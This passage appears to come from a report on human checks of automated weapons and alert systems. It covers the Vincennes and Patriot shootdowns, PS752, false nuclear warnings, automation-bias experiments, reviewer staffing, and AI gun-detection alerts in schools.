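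The base rate should have favoured identifying the aircraft as an airliner. The region's Oman control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, while the last confirmed Iranian air force attack on shipping had been five months earlier. But the gun battle made an air attack much more likely than on an ordinary morning, and Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with American ships in April.

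It is unclear whether more time would have helped. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft was possibly a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, operators judged that it was a pilgrimage flight, and their captain did not consider it a threat, partly because it wasn't heading for his ship. Checking the altitude readout takes a few seconds, and Crowe recommended that air-warfare officers confirm important reports, especially any that change their understanding of the situation just before firing. He doubted that a correct altitude would have settled the matter, but Crist thought that the report of a descent may have been pivotal.

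The American military was investigating its own people when it found no culpable conduct, and it lacked the airliner's flight recorders. Its finding on the altitude is credible, however, because it used the ship's own tapes to contradict the crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. That account might have lasted without the ship's tapes.

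### The Patriot losses of 2003

A Patriot crew in Kuwait made the opposite error early on 23 March 2003, local time, by trusting a system that was wrong. A British Tornado was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The crew interrogated the object with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which sends a coded signal for aircraft to answer, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

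The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The soldiers had to reach their headquarters through another battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

People formally approved this engagement, but much of the identification came from criteria programmed into the computer earlier. These covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. Training made the crew even less likely to question the result, because it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but gave little attention to recognising false alarms.

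The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. It didn't say how many more seconds this would have taken. Waiting would have risked the crew's lives if the missile had been real. Still, the minute could have been useful if somebody had trained them to watch for such a change.

The Register (2004) reports that Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April as it returned to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. American investigators concluded that the Patriot system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Less is publicly known about what the Patriot crews saw and how long they had to decide, so the Tornado is the better case for judging the human role.

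### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) gives times accurate to about three seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since detection |
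|---|---|---|
| 02:43:56 | The operator detects a target | 0 |
| 02:44:21 | He tries to report it to the coordination centre, but the message does not get through | 25 seconds |
| 02:44:41 | He fires the first missile | 45 seconds |
| 02:45:11 | He fires the second | 75 seconds |

The unit had changed position, and its crew had not aligned the system with north correctly, so every direction on the operator's display was wrong by 107 degrees. An aircraft climbing away from the airport to the southeast looked like one approaching Tehran from the southwest, and the operator classified it as a threat. The airliner was on its normal path, and its transponder was working.

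The coordination centre had cleared the flight about twenty minutes before the operator fired, information that could have corrected his mistake. Janes (2020) suggests that the centre might have noticed the alignment error if his message had arrived. Under Iranian procedures, an operator who couldn't reach the centre had no authority to fire. This was an approval system with a safe default, but the operator could still launch without approval. A lock that needs a code from the centre would have stopped him, though it would also leave a unit defenceless if an enemy jammed its radio.

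This account came from the country that fired the missiles, and DW noted that it was not the final report. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, set up its own inquiry. The Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* agreed that the operator had probably misidentified the airliner, but placed more blame on his superiors. The unit's command should have noticed such a large misalignment, and the Forensic Team concluded that a working chain of command would have prevented the shootdown.

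The two accounts differ on how long there was to find the error. Iran later said that the unit had moved 100 metres about 80 minutes before the launch and had stayed on standby until five minutes before the airliner departed. The Forensic Team couldn't confirm that this move caused the misalignment, and thought that the unit had probably been operational for about six hours. In that case, earlier departures would also have appeared in the wrong part of the sky, and any of them could have revealed the error. The operator had 45 seconds to identify the aircraft, but he and his commanders had much longer to check the equipment.

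### Missile warnings that people rejected

Missile flight time also limits how long people have to respond to a nuclear warning. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take ten minutes or less. Leaders would have part of that time, because staff must first assess the warning and contact them. Three well-known false alarms reached the screens at warning centres.

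| Date and country | What the screens showed | Cause | Why people rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A large Soviet attack | Test data had entered the live warning system | Satellites and radars were reporting no launches |
| 3 June 1980, United States | Two missiles, then 220, with changing totals | A faulty computer chip | The totals made no sense, and the sensors were reporting nothing |
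| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | One American missile, then four more | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds misled a satellite | The duty officer thought a real attack would be much larger |

In 1979 American staff needed about six minutes to dismiss the warning, nearly as long as the Vincennes crew had from detection to firing. Unlike the crew, they were not in a gun battle, and a mistaken launch would have been far worse than the crew's mistake. They also had a better way to check the warning, because the fault lay between the sensors and the screens and they could bypass it by asking the sensor sites directly. The same check worked in 1980.

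In 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, had no immediate independent check on a satellite's false warning of five missile launches. Ground radars could confirm an attack only once the missiles had risen above the horizon, several minutes later. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. He reported a false alarm within minutes, though he later said he had been far from certain. His reasoning was sound, since five launches were much more likely to come from a fault than from a surprise attack, but it would have failed against an enemy who began with a few missiles.

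The evidence does not show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. His job was to report, and others would have decided whether to launch. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation. The case does show the value of having someone between the sensor and the decision who is free to say that a warning makes no sense.

In the American cases, commanders also took reversible precautions. Fighters took off in 1979, and bomber crews started their engines in 1980. Such steps keep options open while the checks continue, although an opponent who sees them may think an attack is coming.

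### The case for automatic defence

With some weapons, there is too little time for a person to check each object. Jones and colleagues list the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range and reaches about 5.5 kilometres. At the speeds in their tables, a Russian Kalibr missile covers that distance in about 20 seconds and a Moskit in about five. Requiring a sailor to approve each engagement would add delay without adding judgment, and would endanger the crew. Supporters of automatic defence conclude that a person who is too slow is not a safeguard. American policy makes an exception for supervised defence against such attacks.

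That argument is persuasive for a fast object that is about to hit a warship. It weakens as the time to decide grows and as more harmless aircraft share the sky. A Patriot crew with a minute and a cruiser crew with several minutes had time for a short check. The Tornado case can support either side. Human approval added almost nothing, as the argument's supporters would predict, but without the crew the system would still have used the same faulty criteria.

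When people no longer approve each engagement, a commander can still limit where, when and against what the system may fire, and state when it must stop. The next table gives possible limits for a missile battery near an airfield.

| Limit | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target class | Only flight profiles of missiles the enemy is known to have | The Patriot criteria covered missiles from around the world |
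| Area | No automatic fire along the published return route | The Tornado was following its published procedure |
| Period | Two hours after an attack warning, then a new decision | An old authority can outlast the danger that justified it |
| Equipment | IFF codes loaded; alignment checked after every move | One battery lacked codes, and another was misaligned |
| Lost contact | Hold fire, except at an object about to hit the battery | The Iranian operator fired without contact |
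| Stop condition | Suspend automatic fire after any suspected loss of a friendly or civilian aircraft | The two Patriot losses came ten days apart |

These limits have drawbacks. An enemy who learns the return route can attack along it, and the Patriot crew fired under the self-defence exception. Limits also work only if the equipment can recognise the condition. A limit such as "no civilian aircraft" has no effect unless the system can identify civilian aircraft. The system can apply an altitude or a map boundary directly, as long as its position and alignment are correct.

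If the commander adds a veto, testers should check whether operators can use it in time. They could insert simulated friendly aircraft among realistic threats, without telling the crew when, and record how many of the wrong engagements the crew stops. If an operator stops only one wrong engagement in ten, the specification should treat the system as automatic and set stricter limits in advance. Otherwise, people may accept looser criteria because they expect the operator to catch errors.

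### Deciding earlier or gaining time

Giving authority in advance lets people think, consult lawyers and test the criteria before a missile is in the air, but they know less about the particular object. The people who wrote the Patriot criteria did not have a one-minute deadline, but they could not know that a Tornado with a broken transponder would be descending towards Kuwait. When a force arrives in the theatre, someone who knows the local threats and flight routes therefore needs to review the peacetime criteria again.

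A force can also detect the object earlier, so that a person has time to decide while it is in view. Jones and colleagues give the DF-17 a flight of about 12 minutes, but their ship's radar detects it only in the last 90 seconds. A sensor network that followed the missile from launch would give the crew about eight times as long. The crew might not know where a manoeuvring missile was heading for much of that time, and an enemy could shorten the flight by firing from closer.

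Distance also adds time to decide. At the airliner's speed, every ten nautical miles between the Vincennes and Bandar Abbas added about a minute and a half, but the ship had to stay near the Iranian coast to protect merchant vessels. Aircraft overhead could have provided visual identification, which Fogarty considered the only positive way to tell a friendly or commercial aircraft from a hostile one. The United States did not have enough aircraft in the region for continuous cover.

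Dispersal and hardening make waiting less dangerous. If a country keeps some of its missiles in submarines at sea, it can still retaliate after an attack, so its leaders don't have to launch on a warning alone. An air defence unit can use shelters and spare radars in the same way. In the earlier formula, these measures reduce *M*, the harm from a threat that gets through, so holding fire becomes a better default. They are expensive, however, and submarines at sea don't protect a city from the first missile.

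Keeping harmless objects out of the area may be easier than telling them from threats in the time available. In his 1988 report, Fogarty proposed that American forces presume an aircraft flying to or from Iran to be harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Such a rule would separate many airliners from likely attackers, but it would put any airliner that had to fly lower at greater risk. In 2020 Iran required its air defence network to clear each flight, but kept the airport open. Closing it for the night would have disrupted travel and cost airlines money, but no operator would have had to tell a departing airliner from an attacker in 45 seconds.

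## Making the approval step a real check

The operator near Tehran had 45 seconds to identify an aircraft. When the targets are buildings or parked vehicles, a headquarters can often give a reviewer several minutes for each case, which is long enough to find some of the software's mistakes. But the reviewer may still glance at the box on the screen for ten seconds and click "approve".

People who do this show *automation bias*, the tendency to check a machine's output less than its accuracy warrants. The term also covers relying on the absence of an alert, as when an officer ignores a road because the system flagged nothing there. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject output they should have trusted. A reviewer who rejected everything would never approve a wrong strike, but would also dismiss every correct warning. The approval step is useful to the extent that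 the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. Each person had 10 or 7 seconds per picture, with some identifying features partly or wholly hidden. After answering, most received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as an AI algorithm or as a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

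People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. If so, a one-hour briefing on AI could make wary officers overconfident.

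The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. The 20, 25 and 16 per cent figures include changes that followed correct advice, which are not errors, as well as changes that followed wrong advice. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because in practice rounds with no time limit they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have got 2.5. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions on AI fully correctly, so very few were at the expert end of the scale.

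In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

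Those percentages understate the problem because the total includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes and practice scores. These rates are more useful to a reviewer because they estimate how often someone who had the right answer available accepts a wrong recommendation.

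The cadets probably resisted wrong advice better, but it is unclear why. The paper suggests that their training helped, but says it cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and any adjustment for skill is rough because it rests on only five practice rounds. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets had three more years to see AI make mistakes. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, in return for a small course bonus.

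Cadets also changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they were told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when they were told it was not, while the young members of the public barely distinguished between the two. Showing a model's test record on the screen may therefore help trained staff, though it could mislead them if the tests took place in different weather or terrain.

### Distrust as an error

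Kahn and colleagues report that distrust was far more common than excessive trust. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of distrust because the advice was right in about half of the rounds, so people would have had to ignore about nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. They also caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

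It also offers the Vincennes as an example, stating that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis, but Aegis never made one.

Reviewers sometimes distrust software without good reason, and that isn't always the safer mistake. If software draws a box around a shepherd near a target, a reviewer who has learned to ignore its boxes may let the strike go ahead. In the missile-planning experiment described below, some participants refused to use an automatic planner because they didn't know its algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. The participant with the best score under time pressure let the planner draft a plan and then corrected part of it.

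### What a deadline changes

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support that people tend not to look for contrary information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. She later helped Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues test part of that claim in an experiment reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. They gave 16 people, mostly MIT students, five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes.

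The time pressure doubled the odds that participants would call on the automatic planner (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Their overall performance did not change detectably. But the planner's answers always met the fixed requirements, such as the right type of warhead, so the experiment does not show whether hurried people would have noticed a dangerous answer.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a real AI model and its actual mistakes. They asked 28 pathology staff, mostly experienced doctors, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a 10-second countdown.

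The AI reduced the typical error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But in 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or 7 per cent, an expert moved from the right side of a clinically important threshold (25 per cent tumour cells) to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Only 29 judgments moved the other way. Some of these changes might have happened without the AI, since people don't always give the same estimate two weeks later.

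This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. The errors seemed larger with the countdown, missing the true value by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but averages over 19 widely scattered cases are imprecise, and chance could produce that gap. The equal counts don't rule out an effect on frequency either, because a study of this size could easily miss a rise of four percentage points. For an approval step, the frequency of these errors matters more than their size, because the officer can only say yes or no, and a wrong yes is equally fatal whether the officer was slightly or badly mistaken.

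The result is firmer when all the judgments are counted. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Together, the two experiments are fair evidence that people rely on software more when short of time, but not that they accept many more wrong answers.

### Errors that almost never appear

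A reviewer may also miss mistakes because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. When objects appeared in half of the pictures, people missed 7 per cent of the objects. When objects appeared in 1 per cent of the pictures, they missed 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of possible remedies.

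Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which specialists missed 30 per cent of cancers mixed into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12 per cent of the same cancers when cancer was common. The effect can be much larger for very rare objects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

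The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed lay in areas they had never looked at directly. Other misses are motor errors. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some searchers get so used to answering "absent" that they respond before they have finished looking. Letting reviewers withdraw an approval shortly after giving it would catch some of these errors and add a few seconds per case.

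The alert threshold therefore partly determines which mistakes a reviewer misses. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, wrong recommendations are rare, and the reviewer is likely to approve some of them. If only one alert in eleven is real, the reviewer gets used to dismissing alerts and may dismiss a real launcher. This extends the research by analogy, since a wrong recommendation, such as a tanker lorry labelled "launcher", may look convincing and is often harder to spot than a knife in a bag.

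### From a survey to a war

None of these people thought a mistake would kill anyone. The cadets were about 22 years old, worked alone for a median of 12 minutes, and had a guide to the features that distinguished the two sides' aircraft. A headquarters officer may be ten hours into a shift with a general waiting for an answer, and has no guide to which truck carries shells. But the officer also has experience, colleagues to ask and a strong reason to be careful.

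It's hard to predict whether the officer would make more or fewer errors than the participants in the experiments, but the participants probably had one advantage. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, so they had no reason to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a force improves its software from 80 to 98 per cent accuracy, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, but the overall result could still be better because there would be far fewer errors to catch.

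The experiments show that trained people sometimes accept wrong advice that they had the means to reject. To find out how often this happens at a particular headquarters, it has to test its own staff on its own cases, because the rate can't be taken from the experiments.

### A thousand cases in a day

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 cases in 24 hours, roughly the number of targets Central Command says it struck on the first day of the war with Iran. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the cases require 20,000 minutes of work. One continuously staffed desk provides 1,440 minutes a day, so the headquarters needs 14 reviewers on duty at all times, or 42 people in three eight-hour shifts, before allowing for meals or illness. If only five reviewers are on duty at a time, they can spend about seven minutes on each case. If they take the full 20 minutes, they will finish 360 cases and leave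 640 unreviewed.

Even 14 reviewers are too few in practice, because cases don't arrive evenly. Reviewers who are idle at 3:00 can't use that time for a rush of cases at 4:00. The next table shows long-run average waits, assuming that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely around an average of 20 minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of their time spent reviewing | Average wait before review starts |
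|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99% | Almost 3 hours |
| 15 | 93% | 13 minutes |
| 16 | 87% | 5 minutes |
| 18 | 77% | 1 minute |

Adding a fifteenth reviewer increases the staff by 7 per cent but cuts the wait by more than 90 per cent, because it adds spare capacity. Fourteen reviewers can handle only eight more cases a day than they receive, so they would need five days to clear 40 extra cases that arrived at once from a satellite pass. Sixteen reviewers can handle 152 more than they receive and would clear the same 40 in about six hours. If a day began with an empty queue, the wait with 14 reviewers would stay under three hours that day, but it would still be growing at midnight.

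Reviewers usually speed up rather than let a queue grow like this. According to older research summarised by Boussemart and colleagues, people cope with too little time by working faster, skipping information and giving less attention to whatever they consider unimportant. If the five reviewers cut their time per case from 20 minutes to seven, each will decide alone what to skip. One may stop checking the date of the image and another may stop looking at neighbouring buildings, but the log will record an approval either way. A commander who can't provide more staff should decide which checks are compulsory and accept that the team will review fewer cases.

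### What each safeguard costs

Designers have several ways to make reviewers examine cases more carefully, and nearly all of them take time. The table shows roughly how much time each would add for the same 1,000 cases, which already need 333 hours of review a day. The assumptions are invented, and a buyer should replace them with measured times.

| Measure | Assumption | Extra reviewer time per day |
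|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges the raw data before seeing the recommendation | 2 minutes per case | 33 hours |
| Screen shows data age and contrary evidence | 1 minute per case to read it | 17 hours |
| A second person reviews every case | 20 minutes per case | 333 hours |
| Planted false alerts | 50 a day | 17 hours |
| Right to delay without penalty | 10 more minutes of work on one case in 20 | 8 hours |
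| Limit of three cases per reviewer per hour | None | None, but further cases wait or lapse |

Fourteen reviewers together have less than three spare hours a day. If a headquarters adds any of the first five measures without adding staff or reducing the number of cases, the reviewers will have less time for reviews.

Reviewers could record their own judgement from the raw data before seeing the software's label. A reviewer who writes down "truck, perhaps civilian" before seeing the label "launcher" has to notice the disagreement. The aircraft experiments always used this order, so they don't show how much worse people would have done if the advice had come first. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently, while overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. That favours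 recording a judgement first over showing reviewers a paragraph of machine-written reasons. The reviewer would still know that the software had flagged something. Mixing in some scenes that it didn't flag would weaken that hint, but would give reviewers more cases to check.

**Data age and contrary evidence.** A screen can easily show "image taken 26 hours ago". Evidence against a recommendation is harder to provide, because a person or program has to look for it in a source that didn't produce the recommendation, such as a current map or a register of aid offices. In the Kabul case, the useful entry would have been the aid organisation's name. Old information about a site's use also matters in the later account of failed checks at Minab. Displaying information isn't enough if nobody looks at it, as with the altitude readout on the Vincennes. Requiring the reviewer to type the image's date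 or answer the strongest contrary point makes this information harder to skip. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that an interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system.

A second reviewer adds less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each catches 70 of every 100 errors. If their failures are independent, the second catches 70 per cent of the 30 that the first misses, which adds 21 and brings the total to 91. But suppose 20 of the 100 errors leave no trace in the footage, so that neither reviewer can catch them, and each independently catches 70 of the other 80. Together they then catch only about 79. The second reviewer finds about nine more errors instead of 21, in the same 333 hours.

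The two should therefore work separately and, where possible, from different information. If one watches the video and the other checks maps and reports, their misses may overlap so little that together they catch more than 91 per cent. Seating them side by side is less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that pairs who searched together in a study by Wolfe and others did not find more rare targets. A second reviewer who sees that the first has clicked "approve" may also treat the matter as settled.

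With a fixed staff, adding a second review also halves the time for each. If one reviewer with 20 minutes catches 70 per cent of the errors, two reviewers with ten minutes each will together catch more only if each catches more than 45 per cent, assuming they miss errors independently. If there are some errors that neither reviewer can detect, each must catch a larger share overall.

**Planted false alerts** make mistakes less rare and show supervisors who is catching them. The evidence that they improve detection is mixed. Wolfe and others tried seven remedies. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised the number of false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback* reports some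 success with the two methods in its title, but a headquarters that lies to its officers about their record will soon lose their trust. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn.

Planted cases are more convincing as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to improve it. They can also cause false alarms, as test data in a live American warning system did in 1979. The software must give each planted case a mark hidden from the reviewer and block the case from reaching a weapon, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers must also know that they may never dismiss a strange case as "probably a test".

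A right to delay an approval differs from a compulsory delay. Forcing people to respond more slowly was among the remedies that failed, presumably because they waited without looking any further. An officer who asks for ten more minutes usually has something to find out. No experiment described here tests such a right in a headquarters, but incentives do affect how people search. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when these earned a larger reward than common ones, although rarity still had the stronger influence. A commander who praises fast approvals and questions every delay rewards officers for not looking further. A launcher can drive away during a delay, so the officer should record the question that the delay is meant to answer.

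A limit on cases per hour protects the time reviewers have for each case but doesn't ensure that they use it well. The limit also needs a rule for the cases above it. A headquarters can let an unreviewed case lapse without a strike, but an air defence battery can't let an incoming missile go unaddressed. If staff can override the limit whenever they are busy, it won't protect review time on the days when it is needed.

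### A test with known errors

A buyer can measure how much a review step adds by inserting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. The result would also provide information about checking time that is missing from the DASH experiments.

The test team starts with past cases whose answers it knows and alters some of them. It might label a tanker as a launcher, replace a current image with one from two years ago, shift the coordinates by 200 metres or add a clinic next door. A careful person should be able to find one group of errors using the normal screen, while a separate group should require an outside source. The people who will do the job then review the cases on the real interface, without knowing how many are wrong. The team assigns each case a time limit at random and plots the share of errors caught against the time allowed.

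| Time per case | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30% | 8% |
| 3 minutes | 52% | 7% |
| 7 minutes | 66% | 6% |
| 20 minutes | 70% | 6% |

The last column is needed because a reviewer can catch errors without checking anything. Someone who rejects 30 per cent of everything at random will catch about 30 per cent of the errors.

If 50 of the 1,000 daily cases are wrong, the five reviewers with seven minutes per case will catch 33 of them, and 14 reviewers with 20 minutes per case will catch 35. The nine extra people on duty prevent two wrong approvals a day. A commander may well think that preventing two mistaken strikes justifies the extra staff, but since the curve has almost levelled off, the same nine people might prevent more if they worked separately with maps and local reports. The purchaser should test that arrangement too,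 and plot each type of error on its own, because reviewers could catch 70 per cent of all errors by catching every wrong vehicle and no outdated image.

The main practical difficulty is the number of cases. With 100 inserted errors at each time limit, a result of 70 per cent is accurate to within about nine points. If one case in 20 is wrong, as in the example, each time limit requires 2,000 cases, which would take 667 hours to review at 20 minutes each. Making half the cases wrong reduces this to 67 hours, but the research on rare targets suggests that it would make the reviewers look much better than they are. A reasonable compromise is to compare the time limits using a high error rate, then test one of them at a realistic rate. People also try harder when they know they are in a trial, so the trial should be followed by planted cases during normal operations.

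Such a test can also settle the objection that human review adds delay without accuracy. The objection is correct for a particular review step if reviewers catch few errors, and no more in 20 minutes than in one, or if they reject right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. The test needs more than 20 errors at each time limit, because with 20 it could not reliably distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 80.

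A flat curve may also mean that the reviewers lacked useful information. If they saw only the image that misled the software, the team should repeat the test with an independent source. If the curve then rises, the reviewers had too little information to make use of the extra time, and the purchaser should add the source before extending the review time. If it stays flat, the purchaser should remove or redesign the step, and the force should stop counting it as a safeguard when deciding what the software may recommend and where.

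## Sending, checking and withdrawing civilian alerts

In a headquarters that requires approval, a case that the reviewer rejects goes no further. Civilian alerts often go to many phones at once, so rejecting one after it is sent does not protect people who already have it and act on it. Whoever finds the mistake has to reach everyone who received the alert, including people who got it second-hand.

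Checking before sending avoids this problem, but it delays real alerts and still lets some mistakes through. ZeroEyes, an American company whose software searches school camera feeds for guns, has its analysts confirm each detection before they notify a school or the police. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that a middle school locked down despite this check. The principal then asked parents to talk to their children about "pretending to have a weapon", so the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

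Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a similar product called Omnilert. The company's staff check an image before they send an alert, and the school district's reviewers check the image again while other recipients are already reading the alert.

### Kenwood High School, 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. Omnilert flagged him while he was holding a bag of crisps. Police arrived, many with guns drawn, handcuffed all four teenagers and found no weapon. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives most of the times below. The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026).

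| Time | Event | Who knew that reviewers had cancelled the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert goes out for review | Nobody, since they had not yet seen it |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant cancel it | These three, and any recipient who read the notice |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | Apparently neither of them |
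| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers | The sergeant, but apparently not the dispatcher |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | Apparently not the officers at the scene |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* places the alert's cancellation after the search. The school system's timeline and the lawsuit both place it about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Their account is more credible because the two sides agree on it despite disagreeing about so much else.

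Under the district's rules, only its safety office decides what happens to an alert. If the reviewers validate it, they call the police, and if they cancel it, nobody acts. Principals receive the messages for information only. But the software could not stop the principal from phoning a police officer.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why she did. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the picture. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook the words announcing the cancellation. The principal said she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after hearing that the police had cleared the school grounds.

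A lawyer for the four students, who sued in November 2026, says instead that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. No court has ruled on this. If she missed the notice, the district needed a way to know she hadn't read it. If she read it and disagreed, she needed to raise her objection with the reviewers, and the police needed to hear that the reviewers disagreed with her.

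The cancellation notice also didn't go to everyone who received a copy of the alert. According to the complaint, it went to the original recipients, while the principal sent a screenshot to the school's officer, who forwarded it to the police. By 7:23 the officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description left out that software had made the detection and that three people had rejected it. One of the three worked for the police department, yet its precinct sent at least six cars. The students' lawyers say the officers also had the picture of Allen and the crisps. If so, the officers could have used it to check the alert before they drew their guns.

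The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. Suppose each recipient has a 5 per cent chance of missing a cancellation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is then 54 per cent with 15 recipients and 14 per cent with three. Most missed cancellations do no harm because the recipient wouldn't have acted on the alert anyway, so a district could run such a system for years before one caused harm.

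According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence score of 90 per cent. The inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. That figure covers alerts with all scores, so it doesn't give the error rate at 90 per cent, but a recipient who read the score as the chance of a gun was probably far too alarmed. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents the same finding as a 99 per cent false-positive rate. This slightly overstates it, because an alert about a police officer's own pistol would be correct and still need no response.

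The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes moving objects, not a person's race. Allen, who is Black, and his family had reason to ask for a fuller answer. A model can make more mistakes about one group even if race is not an input, and testing for this requires comparing false-alarm rates between groups. Even if the detector were unbiased, the principal or the police might have treated white students differently.

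### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

Chicago's police used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire. The company's staff could reject a sound before anyone in the city acted on it. If they confirmed it as a probable gunshot, the city's emergency centre dispatched officers, who reported what they found. The last step was usually to enter a code in a database.

In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General counted those codes for 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021.

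| Result | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
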